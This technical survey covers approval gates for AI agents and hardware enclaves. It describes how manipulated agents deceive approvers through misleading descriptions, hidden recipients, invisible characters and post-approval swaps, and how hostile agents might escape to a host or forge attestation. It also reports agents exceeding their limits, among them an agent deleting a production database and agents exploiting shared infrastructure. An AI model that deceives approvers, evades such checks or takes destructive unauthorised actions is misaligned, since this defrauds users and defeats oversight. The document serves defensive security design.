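Banks already combine the first two protections. European rules for remote payments require that the payer see the amount and the payee, and that the approval code become invalid if either changes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses these rules as a model for approving agents' actions.

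### A card built from the tool call

Their design, Agent Step-Up, extends the approach of aiAuthZ, Kodathala's earlier gate. A gateway on a separate machine turns each tool call into a standard record and hashes it. If the policy requires approval, the gateway sends a page to the user's phone with a card generated from that record. The phone then signs with a passkey, a key that stays on the user's device and works like a security key. Write *h* for the hash of the record, *i* for the approval's identifier, *n* for the nonce and *g* for the hash of any standing permission the user grants at the same time. The phone signs a challenge that is essentially:

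`c = H( h, i, n, g )`

The gateway then carries out its stored copy of the call, so nothing the agent sends afterwards can change it.

Much of the work went into preventing an agent from manipulating the card. The title lists every recipient, including blind copies. The card marks invisible characters, so an agent cannot push a harmful command off the screen with thousands of blanks. Argument names chosen by the agent appear in their own section, so the agent cannot pass one off as a trusted label such as "Verified". The agent's explanation goes in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

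These precautions address weaknesses in existing products. Kodathala and colleagues tested the approval forms in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 to a different account produced identical approval requests, and both went through after the user accepted. The standard already directs sensitive approvals to a different mode. The researchers were also able to measure, in eight approval mechanisms, whether something other than the approver could change an action between approval and execution. In four of them, it could.

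### Results with simulated approvers

In one experiment, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting an attacker's action. The researchers paired ordinary AgentDojo tasks with injected ones to make 609 cases. When a simulated approver compared the agent's description with the task, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With the card, 3% succeeded, all of them actions the policy allowed without approval.

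The card's benefit depends on which text the approver trusts. A simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible let through 54% of attacks even with the card. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. When the agent described its actions honestly and the approver sometimes overlooked details, 20% of attacks succeeded with a display of only the payee and amount, compared with 6% with the full card.

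Kodathala and colleagues also gave 15 current language models 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% with the card. In one request, the user wanted a report emailed to a manager, and the agent had added a blind copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved this request from the agent's description but refused it with the card.

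The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when given the card, and none when given the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, because the models objected to placeholder text, such as "report placeholder", that stood in for real content. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. No people took part, so the results do not show how often a tired accountant would notice a changed account number.

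Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in a web browser in *The Verifiable Action Card*. Their card takes the recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit. On one test page, a button labelled "Save draft" sent 5,000 to an attacker. An ordinary dialog repeated the label, and the simulated approver accepted it every time.

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
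|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Dialog based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Card based on the actual form | 0% | 78% |

The zero result is partly due to the setup, because the simulated approver refused every action that the card flagged as high risk. It shows that the card flagged the attacks or a later check stopped them, but not that people would respond to the flags. The later check compares the outgoing request with the approved recipient and amount, and it blocked an attack that swapped the recipient after approval.

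### Whether the display needs its own device

In Kodathala and colleagues' scripted tests, a trusted card on the agent's own computer did as well as one on a phone simulated in software in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version offered standing permissions. The researchers report that the second device added nothing measurable, but they never let an attacker tamper with the computer's display.

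The Bybit attackers did tamper with a display, so these results are not evidence against using a separate screen. But a separate screen helps only if its text comes from an independent source. Agent Step-Up's phone shows a page that the gateway supplies, and the passkey signs a challenge without displaying it. Kodathala and colleagues' formal proof that only approved actions execute therefore assumes that the page accurately shows what is being signed. They show that an attacker who controls the page can display one card and obtain a signature for another, much as happened at Bybit. A hardware wallet that decodes the transaction it is about to sign avoids this assumption, but its decoder must be correct.

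A trusted display on a protected part of the same computer may be enough for a company that mainly worries about a manipulated agent. For transfers as large as Bybit's, the screen should be part of the device that holds the key.

### Scripts and large code changes

The details of a payment fit on a small screen, but a shell script may contain hundreds of commands whose effects depend on files, network replies and the time of day. A short summary has to omit most of this, possibly including the harmful part. An approver can sign the exact hash of a 3,000-line code change, but reading the change at 300 lines an hour would take ten hours.

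Weng's prototype tries to explain commands without relying on the agent. For example, an agent might describe a command as applying "recommended editor settings" when the command hides an instruction to download and run a program. The prototype decodes the instruction and warns the user that the command runs code from the network. For a command such as `python3 deploy.py`, it also reads the script. When it cannot determine what something does, as with a compiled program, it tells the user instead of treating it as safe.

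Weng tested the prototype on two public collections of commands. The first contained 1,330 ways of misusing ordinary Unix programs. The prototype flagged 90% of them, but gave a specific warning for only 405 and marked the other 792 as impossible to inspect. It let the remaining 10% pass without a prompt. Most of those only wrote to places such as temporary folders, but 21 were real gaps, such as an editor that can start other programs.

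The second collection contained 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype prompted for approval on 95.9% of them and marked 87% as impossible to inspect, usually because the program was not on its list of trusted tools. At these rates, an approver would soon stop reading the prompts. Expanding the list would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through, since every missed command used a trusted tool. Weng calls the work a proof of concept. It assumes that the agent cannot bypass the check or alter the display, and it implements neither protection.

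An operator can make the approval of a script more useful by first running the script on a copy of the data and showing the approver the result. "This will change 40 customer addresses" is easier to judge than the script itself. But such a summary is incomplete if the script sends emails or calls outside services, because a trial run must either block those effects or cause them.

### Changes between approval and effect

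Even a correct display can become out of date. Suppose a manager approves an email to "project-team", a list of five employees, and somebody adds an outside consultant to the list before the email is sent. The tool call still contains "project-team", so its hash still matches the approval, but the consultant also receives the email.

Zhang calls this problem stale consent in *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (2026). The proposed software gate, EffectGuard, makes a trial run, asks the user to approve the resulting effect, and works out the effect again just before execution. Write *x* for the tool call, *s₀* for the state of the system at approval, *s₁* for its state just before execution and *E* for the effect:

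`carry out x only if E(x, s₁) is contained in E(x, s₀)`

In the email example, *E(x, s₀)* has five recipients and *E(x, s₁)* has six, so the gate stops the message. If somebody had left the list instead, the new effect would fall within the approved one and the gate would allow the email.

Zhang tested 1,377 actions proposed by language models in four simulated settings. Approving the tool, the session or the arguments allowed harmful broader effects in 7.8% of cases (about 107). EffectGuard allowed none of these effects and didn't wrongly block any actions. Requiring the data to stay exactly as they were at approval also prevented the harm, but it blocked harmless changes too. Zhang designed the settings to study this problem, so 7.8% is not an estimate of how often it happens in real use.

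A change after approval can remove the reason for an action without changing its effect. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a user approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor. The payment would still send the same sum to the same account, so the formula's comparison of effects would not stop it. The design ties each approval to the state of the task, including the vendor's status, so blocking the vendor invalidates the approval.

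Somebody has to decide in advance which facts to tie to the approval. If the list covers the vendor's status but not whether the delivery is disputed, the payment goes through despite a dispute. Tying the approval to every fact in the database would avoid such omissions, but an unrelated edit could then cancel a legitimate payment.

As with a running total, the last check and the action must form one indivisible step. A company can do this when both happen in its own database. When a bank makes the payment, the company can check its records just before sending the request, but it cannot freeze the bank's records while the request is in transit.

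## The 2025 attacks on secure enclaves

In autumn 2025, researchers broke the secure enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars. They attacked the protected hardware itself, whereas the thieves who robbed Bybit did not need to break the signers' hardware wallets. None of the researchers attacked a gate for AI agents, but a gate that runs its policy check in such an enclave relies on the same protection. The attacks do not apply to HSMs, security keys or relays, because these do not depend on a server's encrypted memory.

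### What an enclave promises

Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* lists the promises of secure enclaves as privacy and integrity of the user's data and correctness of the computation, even on a remote server the user does not control. In a refund gate, privacy keeps the signing key secret, integrity stops anyone from raising the 500-dollar cap, and correctness means the gate applies its rules as written.

The payment interface may be in another building, so it needs evidence that it is dealing with the real gate. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains how remote attestation provides this. The processor signs a report on the code and the state of the machine with an attestation key, and the chip maker's certificates vouch for that key. The gate can have its own public key included in the report. Write *A* for the attestation key, *H* for the hash function and *K* for the gate's public key:

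`report = Sign_A( H(code), firmware version, K )`

The interface checks the certificates and compares *H(code)* with the expected gate's fingerprint. From then on, it accepts authorizations that match *K*.

An attacker who learns *A* can write a false report with the right code fingerprint and the attacker's own public key. A program on an ordinary computer can then pose as the gate and approve a refund of 50,000 dollars. In Intel's designs, the attestation key is in the server's main memory while in use, so an attack that exposes the memory's contents can also let the attacker forge reports.

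According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, even a genuine report proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. If the gate reads its policy from a file after it starts, *H(code)* is the same whether the cap is 500 dollars or 50,000. So either the report or each authorization must also identify the policy in force.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

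All three attacks require attaching a device to a server's memory. The processor encrypts what it stores there, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, which Sakurai identifies as a major root cause of the attacks. An earlier Intel design for personal computers did not have this weakness. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that the change came with an effort to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

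Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the Battering RAM attack works against SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, says the equipment costs less than 50 euros. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap costs less than 1,000 dollars. TEE.fail extended that work to the newer DDR5 memory at a similar cost.

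| Attack | Products affected | Access and cost | Promise that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Limited access to the motherboard, under 50 euros | Mainly integrity |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Access to the server, under 1,000 dollars | Mainly privacy, including that of the attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Access to the server, under 1,000 dollars | Privacy, and through it Intel's attestation |

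Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about 170,000 dollars. Hobbyists can afford it at the price Chuang and colleagues give, so the expense no longer protects a gate that can approve a 500,000-dollar transfer.

The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date, so a payment interface could not have detected the attack by checking the firmware version. They also defeated the protection of applications that use Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which extends enclaves to graphics processors. They presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own and ran the work without protection.

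The researchers also targeted Secret, a blockchain whose computers all share one master key, and showed that breaking a single enclave was enough to get the key. Similarly, if 1,000 gates share one signing key, an attacker can break the enclave on the least guarded server and forge authorizations for all the gates. Giving each gate its own key limits the damage to one gate.

### Replies from the chip makers

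Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand such physical attacks, as it had written in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later attack of that name. AMD also declined to provide mitigations for Battering RAM, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), and later for TEE.fail, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). None of these notices addresses the effect on Nvidia's customers.

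The makers are right that they had excluded physical attacks, but Chuang and colleagues found many applications that used enclaves precisely to avoid trusting the server's operator. A company that bought an enclave for this reason is protected from the operator's software but not from physical attacks by the operator's technicians.

Some newer Intel Xeon processors have an integrity mode that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel does not present it as an answer to TEE.fail, which reads memory without altering it. Chuang and colleagues report Intel as saying that no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors. Sakurai considers it unrealistic in 2026 to wait for a hardware fix.

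The available remedy is to prove who manages a machine. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, write that attestation alone does not identify a machine's operator. In their draft for Intel, the owner signs a statement linking the machine's unique identifier to the owner's name. The payment interface could then accept a gate only if it runs on a server belonging to the company or its chosen cloud provider. Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* describes a similar scheme in which both the data center operator and the chip maker vouch for the hardware.

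Sakurai's design covers Intel, AMD and Arm, although the Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available. The design added about five milliseconds to each attestation check on Intel's hardware. Stealing an attestation key from another server does not defeat it, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the identifier of the server it came from. An owner can also withdraw the endorsement of a compromised server without waiting for the chip maker.

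These statements can go out of date. Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default, so a server sold after two years could appear to belong to its former owner for another three. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. Owners can also withdraw statements separately, but this works only if the verifier checks for withdrawals.

### Four adversaries and the need for hands

Supporters of hardware gates can reply that physical attacks do not matter because an agent cannot carry them out itself. Whether they are right depends on who is attacking the gate.

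The reply holds for an agent that can act only through its tools. It cannot attach anything to a server, and a shell inside a virtual machine does not give it control of the host machine. It could still ask a person to do the physical work. The agent in the AISI case tried to get a human maintainer to accept malicious code, and another agent might send a data center a false work order to fit a part. Staff can prevent this by confirming such orders with a known employee. Such an agent would have easier options anyway, such as going around the gate or making a fraudulent request that the policy allows.

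The reply fails against an agent that controls its host's firmware and hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, broke AMD's SEV-SNP from that position in 2026, without physical access. The attack could read and change the protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD acknowledged the flaw and planned to issue a CVE for it. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, describes another attack, in which a malicious hypervisor turns AMD's security processor into a confused deputy.

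*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack that also needs only software. It extracts the root secret from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, and the attacker can then forge reports for any firmware version. To use this attack, an agent would first have to escape its virtual machine and take over the host, which is much harder than misusing a shell. But OpenAI's agents did exploit flaws in shared infrastructure during the Hugging Face incident, so an operator should not assume that an agent can't take over the host.

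The reply does not apply to a malicious data-center operator or a single dishonest technician, since both have physical access to the hardware. Proof of ownership helps if the attacker runs some other data center, because the payment interface will reject the attacker's servers. But if the attacker works where the gate runs, the proof will be valid. Sakurai explicitly excludes such attackers and makes the organization responsible for its own physical security. A company therefore still needs locked cages, access records and a reason to trust the people with keys.

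The last adversary is a supplier, who can tamper with a server before the agent runs on it. Shen and Qin warn that someone in the supply chain could implant code in certain AMD machines, which would still start normally. Buyers who do not use attestation are most exposed. Reinstalling the official firmware removes the implanted code but not an added physical device. A company that registers a tampered server as its own will vouch for it in good faith. Attestation can't reveal a dishonest chip maker, because the chip maker signs the certificates.

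### Comparison with a software gate on another machine

An operator who worries that the agent will take over its host can move the gate to another machine, as aiAuthZ does in ordinary software. The agent can then reach the gate only over the network. The operator can also put an enclave on that machine.

| Question | Enclave on the agent's machine | Software gate on another machine | Enclave on another machine |
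|---|---|---|---|
| What must an attacker compromise? | The agent's host, then the enclave | The other machine or an administrator's account | The other machine, then the enclave |
| How does the operator repair a fault? | Software update, chip maker's update or new processor | Software update | Software update, chip maker's update or new processor |
| Who can change the policy? | Whoever can sign a new one | Any administrator of that machine | Whoever can sign a new one |

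A mistake in the gate's own program defeats all three designs. If the program misreads 5,000 dollars as 500, an attacker can exploit the error just by sending a request for 5,000 dollars. An enclave doesn't prevent this, because it protects the program only from the machine around it.

Putting the gate on a separate machine probably does more to contain a hostile agent than putting it in an enclave. An agent that controls the enclave's host can supply false records, withhold requests and try any software attack on the processor. If the gate is on a separate machine, the agent has to find a weakness in a small network service or steal an administrator's password. An enclave on that machine adds protection if somebody takes the machine over.

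The value of that added protection depends on how often the enclave holds. Write *p* for the yearly chance that an attacker takes over the gate's machine, *e* for the chance that the enclave then holds, and *L* for the loss it would prevent:

`yearly value of the enclave = p × e × L`

Suppose *p* is 2%, *e* is 90% and *L* is 2 million dollars. The enclave is then worth 36,000 dollars a year, slightly more than the 32,000 that hardware added to the cost of the payment gate in the earlier example. If a newly published attack lowers *e* to 50%, the enclave's value falls to 20,000 dollars, which is less than the hardware costs. These numbers are invented, but they show why the enclave's strength matters even when the attacker has to take over a machine first.

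A software gate is easier to repair than an enclave, because its operator can correct the program without waiting for anyone else. If an attacker may have copied the signing key, the operator also has to replace it and set the payment interface to reject the old one. If the gate runs in an enclave and the fault is in its program, the operator has to take the same steps and also add the new code's fingerprint to the payment interface. If the fault is in the processor, the operator has to wait for the chip maker to fix it.

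Sometimes the maker can help. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware fixes from December 2025 for a different flaw that requires physical access, although AMD considered that flaw outside its promises too. AMD's attestation design is also supposed to make such updates effective after an older version has been broken. In simplified form, each firmware version *v* from 0 to 255 has its own secret:

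`secret for version v = root secret hashed (255 − v) times`

Hashing the version 6 secret gives the version 5 secret, but nobody can feasibly reverse the hash. An attacker who breaks version 5 therefore can't forge a report from version 6, so requiring version 6 protects a payment interface from that attacker.

Shen and Qin's attack on Milan obtained the root secret, from which an attacker can compute the secret for every firmware version. Requiring an update no longer helps, because the attacker can forge a report that lists the updated version. The attack begins with a flaw in the chip's first startup code, which nobody can change after manufacture. AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action, since the attack depends on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. An operator with high-value gates on these processors would do better to replace the processors, or at least stop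 relying on their reports.

The enclave's clearest advantage is control of the policy. On an ordinary machine, any administrator can edit the refund cap or replace the program that checks it. An enclave can reject a policy that lacks the right signature, and attestation exposes a replaced program as long as the attestation key is safe. Attackers can still target the computer where staff sign policies, like the maintenance workstation in the Triton attack. The company also has to trust the chip maker.

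A company that trusts its own administrators can therefore start with a software gate on a separate, tightly restricted machine. An enclave is more useful when another firm runs that machine, but the company then also depends on that firm to keep attackers away from the hardware.

### Hardware-bound identity for agents

Hardware can also identify the device an agent sends its requests from. Keycard, which sells controls for agents, and Smallstep, which sells device identity, announced a joint product in March 2026. TechSpective's description of it is based on an interview with the heads of both companies, who have an interest in its success and gave no test results.

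Smallstep first checks the device through its built-in security chip, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) or Apple's Secure Enclave. The chip proves that it belongs to a particular trusted device. If the check succeeds, Smallstep issues a certificate tied to that device, and Keycard can give the agent short-lived credentials for a single task. Otherwise, the agent gets no credentials. Keycard also applies a policy to the agent's tool calls.

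Mike Malone of Smallstep compares the keys that most agents now use to a password. Like bearer tokens, they work for anyone who copies them. The new certificate addresses this weakness because it is useless without the secret key in the device's chip. The system would also stop an agent from moving to an unregistered computer and requesting credentials there.

Malone's claim that an attacker would need a physical presence on the device is too strong, because malware or a manipulated agent already running there may be able to use the key without copying it. Suppose a registered laptop passes the check, and five minutes later its agent reads a prompt injection and requests a 500-dollar refund for the attacker. The request is fraudulent even though the laptop is genuine, its chip is intact and the certificate is valid. Only Keycard's policy could stop it, and the policy would need information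 about the purchase.

Device identity does not establish who asked for the action either, because an outsider's message can reach an agent on the right laptop. aiAuthZ instead requires the user's signature on the message itself. Malone adds that hardware checks allow longer sessions, so people sign in less often. But longer sessions also give a manipulated agent more time to act unless its credentials expire with each task.

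moto-westai, writing for West AI Labs, which is developing a competing software gate, argues that most failures of control over agents come from missing or unenforced policies and not from compromised hardware. The examples are the writer's own selection, so they are weak evidence of how common each cause is. The database loss at SaaStr fits the argument, though. Replit's agent used a working credential on the system where it was supposed to run, so a check of the device would have let the deletion through.
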